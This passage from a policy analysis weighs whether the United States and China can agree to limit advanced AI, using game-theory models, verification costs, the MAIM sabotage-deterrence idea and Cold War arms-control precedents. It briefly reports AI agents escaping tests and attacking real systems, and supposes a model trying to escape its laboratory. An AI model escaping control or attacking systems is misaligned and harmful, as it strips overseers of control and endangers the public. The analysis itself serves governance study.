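Fu neither endorsed nor dismissed the executives' warnings. He asked for better regulation and emergency plans for AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, the official Chinese terms that cover loss of control. He wanted people to keep the final say over military uses of AI and governments to avoid an arms race, according to Xinhua. He also objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and said that AI must not become a game for rich countries. Much of his speech was therefore about access to AI, while the Americans had come to discuss whether anyone could control it.

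The choice of speakers may have made the warnings easier for Beijing to discount. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that two Chinese developers were expected to brief the Council, but Xinhua did not name either of them among those who spoke. Three of the four invited speakers ran American companies, and the fourth, Bengio, is Canadian. Chinese officials would have found it harder to suspect that the warnings were an American tactic if a Chinese company had described the same danger.

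### What changed afterwards

Trump had said the day before the session that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. Over the next two months he hosted Xi, accepted a voluntary accord with the companies, created a task force and promised unspecified "joint guardrails". Bessent had also spoken of a possible "notification mechanism", through which the United States and China would tell each other about AI incidents that could affect national security. These steps made AI a more regular subject of talks between the two governments, but none required a developer to slow down.

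China's position at the UN barely changed. On 24 November Fu told the Security Council that countries should avoid stretching the idea of national security too far, putting up technological barriers and inciting confrontation between blocs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He again called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. Xinhua's account does not mention AI escaping human control. The *Qiushi* essay, written for readers in China, had raised that danger in much stronger terms eight days earlier.

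By early December, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on the speed of AI development. Twelve weeks is a short time in diplomacy; governments took more than two years to get from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. But if Amodei's shortest estimate was right, those twelve weeks were nearly half of the time available.

September was also an imperfect test of whether states will act before harm is visible, because an actual attack had already happened in July. That attack made the warnings more believable than a forecast alone, and governments still did little. But it did so little damage that anyone who wanted to wait could treat it as proof that companies can contain their mistakes.

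### How close human-level AI may be

Forecasts of when AI will match people at almost everything have moved much closer. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Both surveys predate AI agents that can work for days without help.

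People inside the companies expect much earlier dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In September 2026 Amodei wrote as though the critical capabilities were still ahead, but close enough that a delay of a year or two would matter. Coxon spoke of superhuman systems arriving soon and of possible extinction before 2030. The value of these companies depends on rapid progress, which is a reason to trust these dates somewhat less.

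Serious danger from AI need not arrive at the same time as human-level AI. A swarm of agents would need to be very good at hacking to take over the internet, but it would not need to be good at law or surgery. A system could also match people at most tasks and remain under control. Agreement that AI has reached human level would therefore be the wrong signal for governments to wait for.

### What a near date does to rivals

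Restraint is more urgent when a catastrophe seems near, because leaders have a personal reason to prevent one that could happen within their own term. Voters are also more likely to demand action against a danger to themselves than against one to their grandchildren.

But in the rough model of a government's choice, a near date also raises *D*, the damage a country suffers if its rival cheats. A government that fell a year behind could catch up if decisive AI were thirty years away, but might lose the contest if it were only two years away. With a near date, governments would also have less time to design inspections, which would make cheating easier and raise *q*, the chance that the rival cheats.

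Leo Szilard's career shows both effects. In 1939 he helped persuade Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, because he feared that Germany would build them first. In July 1945, when Germany had surrendered and the bomb was almost ready, he petitioned the president for restraint. Szilard believed throughout that the weapon was near, but by 1945 he no longer feared that an enemy would get it first.

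AI companies also express both fears. In a May 2026 policy paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Four months later Amodei wanted to slow down, but he presented his plan as a way to gain time without losing America's lead. After he published it, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, Berkowitz reported. These positions could be consistent, since a larger lead would let American companies be more careful. To Beijing, however, they would look like a request for China to stop advancing while the Americans took their time.

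Which effect is stronger depends on what leaders expect to happen to the winner. A leader who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will control it has more reason to hurry as the date approaches, but one who thinks the winner would lose control along with everyone else has no reason to finish first. Amodei's six-month warning was about losing control, whereas Trump assumed the winner would keep it when he said "whoever wins with AI wins." Predicting an earlier date will not change that assumption, and until something does, a more alarming forecast may speed up the race.

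### The score for imminence

The imminence condition is **partly met**. It requires early signs of harm and official forecasts of grave harm within about five years. AI agents have already escaped tests and attacked real systems, which meets the first requirement. But the warnings that give dates come from companies and their employees. Officials in both governments have described parts of the danger as present or approaching, but neither government has publicly said that it expects a loss of control with grave consequences by the early 2030s. The International AI Safety Report, which many governments support, concluded in February that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for this.

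AI is closer to meeting this condition than biological weapons were in 1972, so the score does not by itself rule out a treaty. The score would rise to "met" if an official body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or TC260 published an assessment that forecast grave harm within five years.

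## What it would cost states to limit advanced AI

A leader who accepted every warning of September 2026 would still have to ask what their state would have to give up for a remedy. Governments could protect the ozone layer cheaply because companies could sell other chemicals in place of CFCs. With AI, the sacrifice depends on the remedy, and the possible remedies range from a phone call after an accident to a ban in every country on the most advanced research.

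### Five measures, from the cheapest to the most expensive

The table ranks five measures by what a state would give up. The ratings are judgements, and the last column concerns only loss of control.

| Measure | Growth | Military advantage | Secrecy | Sovereignty | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | None | None | A little | None | Very little |
| Shared testing | Almost none | A little | Some | A little | Little, unless someone can stop a model that fails |
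| Rules above a computing threshold | Little for duties, more for a cap | Some, under a cap | Some | Some | Some, but less each year |
| Paced slowdown | Some | A great deal, mainly for the leader | A great deal | A great deal | Possibly much, if researchers use the time well |
| Verified halt | A great deal, with no fixed end | Any hope of a decisive lead | A great deal | The most | The most, while it lasts |

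Alerts require the smallest sacrifice from states because each government keeps every model it has. GCSP suggests alerts could cover autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, a significant loss of control, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it). An early alert might help a rival country protect its networks from escaped agents. But the rival would also learn that a company has built agents able to escape, and the company would remain free to build more.

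Shared testing could reveal a dangerous ability before anyone gets hurt. But a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains dangerous knowledge, so governments would not want to share every test. GCSP expects them to classify some tests and let scientists standardise others for international use. Finding a dangerous ability protects people only if someone then holds the model back, and Trump's June order gives American officials no power to do that.

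Governments can use a computing threshold to impose duties on the largest models, such as testing, or to ban training them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines such a ban between China and the members of NATO. The cap would weaken as developers learned to do more with less computing. In computer vision, the computing needed to train a model halves every six months, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). At that rate, two years after a fixed cap was set, developers could stay under it and train a model that would originally have needed 16 times as much computing.

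A cap also reduces a government's freedom to change course. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Builders have completed a data centre for frontier AI in as little as four months, so members would need to be able to respond as quickly if an outsider started one. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, includes conditions for ending its limits once the danger has passed. If governments followed this practice with AI, they could not work out in advance how much growth they were giving up.

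A paced slowdown would make governments wait for advanced AI they want. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A's planners want a "verified slowdown" that spreads development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Both countries would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and train new models only in data centres that inspectors had audited.

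Estimates of how much safer limits on advanced AI would make the world are mostly guesswork. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an invented scenario with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If both pause for a year while continuing safety research, it falls to 27 per cent. These figures don't estimate the real risk, and they assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country has built AI that outperforms the best human scientists. If the other country carries on with its own programme after that, even a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

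In the more hopeful version of the model, a one-year pause by the leader alone results in a risk of 29 per cent, almost as low as with a joint pause. But the leader could not safely pause for longer, because the follower would overtake it. The main benefit of an agreement is therefore that it allows a longer pause.

A verified halt would stop the most advanced AI work until researchers could show that continuing was safe, which might take decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under a halt. It rates the risks of loss of control and war as high under a national race to superintelligence. MIRI campaigns for a halt, so these ratings summarize its case and are not independent evidence.

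MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research as well as training. Governments would have to limit what their own scientists may study and let other countries check compliance. MIRI suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building, because the political will for a full agreement does not yet exist.

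The United States and China have shown most interest in the least demanding measures, such as alerts and keeping powerful models away from terrorists. These are easy to accept because they don't restrict either country's own AI programme. For the same reason, they do little to reduce the chance that one of those programmes will produce a system nobody can control.

### What a limit would do to growth

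Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). AI is the main reason for the increase, though some of the spending is for other purposes.

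A president would worry about how stopping AI investment would affect the economy. In *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Wiseman (2026) credits that growth to consumers and the AI boom. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*.

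Slok's figure probably overstates the immediate loss from a slowdown, because American companies buy many of their chips and computers abroad and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled each other out in the third quarter. Shareholders might lose more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in a day in October after its results fell short of forecasts, and investors would presumably react much more strongly to a halt.

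The cost also depends on what governments limit. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million, or over 5 per cent of its value. A ban on new data centres would cause such losses everywhere. But if governments limited only the training of new models, data centres could still earn money by running existing models. The greater loss would be the benefits that better models might have brought, such as new medicines, which nobody can reliably estimate.

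### A game for two states

Falling behind a rival is a different kind of loss because it depends on what the rival does. Suppose two states each decide whether to race for the most advanced AI or hold back. Each would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 6 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do. A state that races alone gains 50 units, and the state it leaves behind loses 50. The table shows the average result for one of the states, first with these invented numbers and then with both risks halved.

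| What the two states do | Risks of 6% and 10% | Risks of 3% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the other holds back | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| It holds back and the other races | −50 − 60 = −110 | −50 − 30 = −80 |
| Both race | −100 | −50 |

With the higher risks, a state whose rival holds back should hold back too, because racing would bring a gain of 50 and an expected loss of 60. If the rival races, however, the state loses 110 by holding back and only 100 by racing. Either mutual restraint or a race can therefore last, depending on what each state expects of the other. A state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

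With the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and lose 50 on average, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The less dangerous technology can thus leave both states worse off.

If alerts and tests, which require little sacrifice from states, made racing half as dangerous, they could also remove each side's reason to stop. They would still be worth having if the states were going to race anyway, since each state would expect to lose 50 instead of 100.

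The two governments also need similar beliefs about the danger. If one believes the lower figures, it will race, and the other will then do better to race too, even if it believes the higher ones.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that real governments face the version of the game in which restraint can last. The paper responds to calls for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, including one in 2024 from a commission that advises Congress on China. Supporters of such a programme assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that, if they are true, racing is self-defeating.

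Their first reason is the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country might attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished building it. Secrecy would not solve the problem. The threatened country would keep up if its spies could steal the research, and would have more reason to attack if they could not.

Katzke and Futerman also think the race would make loss of control both more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. To give one country a decisive lead, it would also have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop safeguards. If people did keep control, the few in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race against China.

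In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks the other is only about 11 per cent likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman therefore believe that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

The answer changes with different numbers. In one of their own examples, an American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races to build superintelligence.

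The main question is whether the risk of racing grows as fast as the gain. In the two-state game, raising the gain from racing alone from 50 to 70 makes racing worthwhile again, unless the risk also rises above 7 per cent. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to expect the two to rise together, since both come from AI's military power, but this affects a government's choice only if its leaders believe it.

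### The cost of checking

Katzke and Futerman doubt that governments could control military AI in general, because it is hard to tell apart from civilian AI. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see and the economy would not yet depend on it. This distinction looked clearer in December 2024 than it does now, because the companies trying to build superintelligence sell each new model they make as they develop it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

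The equipment would be fairly cheap. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. They report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large sites that governments could declare.

Losing secrets would harm states much more. Inspectors may see more than they need to, as the Soviet Union had reason to fear in 1946. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think this risk is the main reason arms control is rare. The problem is worse for cyberweapons because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, they lose most of their value once the other side knows about them, whereas explosives still work after an inspector has counted them.

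Gan shows how the price of monitoring can decide whether an agreement survives. Let *M* be the value to a country of mutual restraint, *R* the value of a race, and *S* the value of cheating without being caught in time. Cooperation is possible if the countries can choose a level of monitoring, *v*, such that

*ln[(S − R) / (M − R)] / w ≤ v ≤ (M − R) / k*

Here *v* is the rate at which monitoring would expose cheating, in discoveries per month, *w* is the number of months in which the other side can still respond, and *k* is the price of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most a country would pay for.

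In Gan's example, *M* is 2.5, *R* is 1, *S* is 3.2, *k* is 27 and *w* is 12 months. The countries need at least 0.032 discoveries a month and will pay for up to 0.056, so they can cooperate. At the minimum rate, a cheat would have a 32 per cent chance of being exposed in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a race is so much worse than restraint. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would pay for only 0.028 discoveries a month, less than they need, so there would be no agreement.

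A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. In this example, *w* falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, by which point the required monitoring costs more than either side will pay. The agreement could last about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring cost half as much. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, so a country that also worried about exposing its secrets would abandon the agreement sooner.

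Rivals in a close race may be the most willing to agree to limits, but their agreement may also be the hardest to check. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to accept limits more readily when they do not know who will win. In Gan's model, however, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

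### Powerful weapons without a substitute

History gives little reason to expect great powers to accept such costs. Emery-Xu and colleagues list international arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

The apparent exceptions are weak. When governments banned biological weapons in 1972, the great powers had nuclear ones, and British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not from developing them, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in orbital weapons. A 1972 treaty between the superpowers limited ballistic missile defences, which did not yet work well, and the United States left it once the technology began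 to look useful.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case, because the leading naval powers scrapped many battleships, which were then the most powerful weapons at sea, and limited the size of new ones. But each power kept a fleet, and they turned to building cruisers, which the treaty restricted less. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for capping a technology than for giving it up.

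This historical pattern may partly reflect hindsight, since historians can usually find reasons why a government did not need a weapon it gave up. There have also been few chances to test the pattern, and leaders have considered breaking it, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did when they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons in 1986.

For many civilian purposes, existing AI could be a tolerable substitute for more advanced AI, but not against a rival with superintelligence. If both sides held back, neither would face such a rival, so reliable inspections could make up for the lack of a substitute.

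Great powers have been more willing to keep weapons from other countries than to limit their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the only approach with a strong record for powerful military technologies, because the strongest states keep what they have. Applied to AI, it would reduce the number of governments and terrorists with dangerous systems, but the United States and China could continue racing to build them.

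### Reasons a limit might be easier this time

Few companies can build the most advanced models, and most of them are in the United States and China. They rely on a narrow supply chain for chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce a large share of those chips. Officials can track chips more easily than bacteria. Private companies do most of the development, and a government can fine or license a company far more easily than it can punish another government.

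These advantages may not last. American export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a stolen copy could spread widely. Many experts expect dozens of actors to be able to build such models by 2035.

The high price of the AI race is another argument for a limit, but a weak one for governments, because investors are paying for most of this race, whereas taxpayers paid for the nuclear one. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. An AI treaty would save governments little money and might cost them growth and tax revenue.

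Danger gives states a better reason to stop than expense does. Finke suggests that states believed so strongly in the danger of nuclear war that they accepted inspections they would otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that these inspections apply mainly to smaller countries, and that no great power has accepted anything as intrusive. Still, a government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would give up much less by agreeing to limit it.

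### The score for low cost

The low-cost condition is **not met**. It requires a workable measure that would have states give up little military or economic advantage. Alerts and tests would require little sacrifice and might help people contain an escaped system, but they would not stop anyone from building one that people could not contain. Preventing that would require the power to stop or delay the most advanced models, and both governments consider progress on those models essential.

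AI would score "partly met" on this condition if terrorist misuse were the only danger, because the great powers could reduce that risk without restricting themselves much. For loss of control, AI scores the same as atomic energy did in 1946. Cheaper and less intrusive inspections would help, but they would not change the score while leaders in Washington and Beijing still expected whoever won the AI race to keep control of its AI.

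## Whether cooperation needs better relations between the rivals first

A limit on AI would be less of a sacrifice for each government if it could count on its rival to obey it too. Whether it can depends partly on how well the two get along, so some scholars think rivals must repair their relations before they can restrain a dangerous technology together. Others think rivals can deal with one shared danger while competing over everything else. A less comforting view is that mutual fear can restrain both sides even if they never trust each other.

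### Détente, narrow cooperation and deterrence

In Sears's account, states find it harder to accept limits when the balance of power is shifting. The stronger state fears that a pause will let its rival catch up, and the weaker one fears that a pause will keep it in second place. Each then has a reason to treat the other's appeals to humanity as a trick.

AI is a hard case for this argument because leaders expect the technology itself to shift the balance of power. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and a few hundred more missiles would not have changed that. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide their rivalry can't wait for a stable balance before they deal with AI, because AI threatens to upset that balance.

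Lewis-Jones also wants the great powers to restore their relations, but with common security as the goal. That idea comes from a 1982 report by an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. The commission's members, who included a former American secretary of state and a Soviet adviser, argued that states with nuclear weapons cannot make themselves safe at each other's expense. They wrote this during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, so rivals can evidently discuss common security before they get along. But governments did little with the idea until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow three years later.

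Waiting for better relations could take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles only 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while the AI companies' warnings concern the next few years.

People who favour narrow cooperation accept that the rivalry will continue. Sullivan, for example, wanted the United States to "compete like hell" within guardrails. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) recommends regular contact before an emergency makes it urgent. Such contact requires little trust, and officials who know each other are less likely to misread an accident. But narrow cooperation is easiest when the shared danger is separate from the rivalry, and advanced AI is close to the centre of the rivalry between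 the United States and China.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman saw the risk that a threatened country would attack its rival's data centres as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the same risk can deter both countries from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

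Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that a government that learned its rival was close to building superintelligence would try to stop the project, because it would expect disaster whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the model's training, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. If both governments know this, neither gains much by trying to dominate the other. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this situation largely exists already. To make it safer, they suggest that governments say which projects would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

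MAIM does not require good relations, but critics have found several weaknesses:

- **Governments may not see the danger coming.** Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show that researchers inside it have discovered a much better way to train a model.
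- **Sabotage only buys time.** In the Cold War, an attacker expected to lose its cities. A country that lost a data centre could rebuild it somewhere better protected, so its rival would have to keep attacking.
- **A false alarm could start a war.** A government might bomb a project that was less advanced than its spies believed, and the victim might have nuclear weapons.
- **Rivals could still race up to the line.** Each could develop AI just short of what would provoke an attack, although nobody knows whether people would lose control before that point.

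Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines, as it did between the superpowers. This is a fair answer to the demand for certainty, but it does not deal with the risk of war. The rough model of a government's choice can include that risk. Let *s* be the chance that a government detects and disables a cheating rival's project in time, *w* the added chance of war, and *W* the harm a war would do. A government then has reason to accept a mutual limit if

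*p × H × r > C + q × (1 − s) × D + w × W*

Suppose the rival is 40 per cent likely to cheat and its cheating would do 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 40. If sabotage would succeed three times in four, the expected harm falls to 10. But if a war would do 600 units of harm, that 30-unit benefit disappears once the threat of sabotage raises the chance of war by 5 percentage points. Even if the threat also halved the chance of cheating, an increase of about 6 points would cancel the benefit.

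The safeguards that Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend would reduce *w*. But governments have to talk to each other to agree on lines and inspections, so the safest version of MAIM needs some of the cooperation it was supposed to replace.

### Four agreements between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements about weapons and disease under very different conditions.

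In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967, and the Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. The two countries supported the effort through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The WHO's assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, five months after Soviet troops began fighting in Afghanistan.

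Neither superpower gave up anything it needed for the rivalry. Both spent money fighting smallpox, which could return to their own people, and both kept samples of the virus in their laboratories. Cooperation also didn't stop the Soviet Union from making the shared danger worse by developing smallpox as a weapon through Biopreparat.

The superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam against a government that the Soviet Union armed. Seven weeks later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed American ratification, but the treaty took effect in 1970. The United States had given up a plan for a nuclear force shared with West Germany and other allies, and the Soviet Union had stopped objecting to American nuclear weapons in Europe that stayed under American control. The countries without nuclear weapons made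 the larger sacrifice, since they promised never to get them while the superpowers promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972, during the détente of the Nixon years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each and to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships used, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still went ahead with the summit where the agreements were signed.

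The timing supports Sears. In 1967 the Soviet prime minister had rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of long-range missiles and no longer had to fear that a freeze would leave it behind. SALT I also fits the case for deterrence, because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. But the superpowers did not limit the number of warheads per missile, a large gap that let both keep adding warheads to their existing launchers.

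**The INF Treaty.** In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) as new American missiles arrived in Europe. Four years later, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each country visited the other's bases. The destroyed missiles were modern, but both sides kept thousands of nuclear warheads on other missiles and on aircraft. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles.

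| Agreement | Relations at the time | What the superpowers gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign, 1958–80 | Alternated between crisis and détente | Money and vaccine, but no advantage over each other |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Tense, with a war in Vietnam | The option of sharing control of nuclear weapons with allies |
| SALT I, 1972 | Détente, despite the same war | Nationwide missile defences and, for five years, more launchers |
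| INF Treaty, 1987 | Improving quickly after a crisis in 1983 | A whole class of modern missiles, though a small share of their arsenals |

Rivals can cooperate while relations are bad. But the superpowers gave up more when their relations were better, and they destroyed modern missiles only when the Cold War was beginning to end. Four agreements can't establish a rule, particularly since relations improved over the same period as the sacrifices grew. The arms talks may also have improved relations. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed missiles at their first meeting in 1985, when neither had much reason to trust the other, and the inspections they later agreed to gave each side evidence that did not depend on trust.

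The evidence that deterrence leads rivals to cooperate is mixed. The superpowers were vulnerable to each other when they signed SALT I and the INF Treaty, but also during years when they agreed on nothing. They came close to nuclear war in 1962 before they took arms control seriously. Rivals competing over AI might not get a comparable warning that leaves everyone alive.

### Trump and Xi meet three times

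American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's return to office and a trade war in 2025 interrupted these contacts, but in 2026 the two governments resumed them at a higher level.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May summit led to a Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, and Bessent promised a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from terrorists. Talks on AI became more formal in September. On 20 September Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, according to *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* by the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026). China's commerce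 ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

After Xi's visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but they gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The difference is harmless, but it shows how quickly each government described a joint agreement in its own terms.

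The September agreements went beyond AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the governments also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and extended their trade truce by two months. None of these steps was a major breakthrough, but some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from getting worse.

### An alert channel without a threshold

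Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House did not define an incident when it announced the incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

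Wang Zhiyuan attributes part of the delay to a dispute over who decides that a threat is serious. He says China wants equal rights for both sides and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. His article is a commentary, which is weaker evidence than an official statement, but the problem he describes is real. A government that can set its own threshold can stay silent about an incident and say it was too small to report. Agreeing on one threshold means each government has to admit when its own companies cross it.

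The threshold also affects which dangers the channel can address. A rule limited to threats to national security would cover an AI attack on a power grid, but it might leave out a case in which developers stopped a model from escaping their laboratory. Such a case would hurt nobody, but both countries could learn a great deal from it about loss of control. Disclosing it would also show the rival what the developers' best model can do, so a government would want to keep it secret.

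### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

At a New York dinner on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would continue to compete but needed to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected the coming dialogue to involve sharing model-testing methods and setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, ifeng's *US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks with China at Shenzhen APEC Meeting* (2026) reported.

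Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim countries. The main result for AI was an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Bessent said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. This appears to go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Officials could disagree about which actions are major, and an officer who takes two seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer would still technically be taking part in the decision.

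The evidence for this understanding also comes mainly from Bessent. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed but preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a general exchange sound firmer than it was.

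Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the other Pacific leaders that he opposed international regulation. The two positions are compatible only if the guardrails are informal or leave each country to regulate itself.

The accounts of the summit did not mention an agreed definition of an incident or a working channel, and they did not describe a session of the AI dialogue. Five days later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still listed the next session as due in November. In a Caixin article, *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?*, Abiri (2026) argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to limits on each country's own companies, which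 the two governments have so far avoided.

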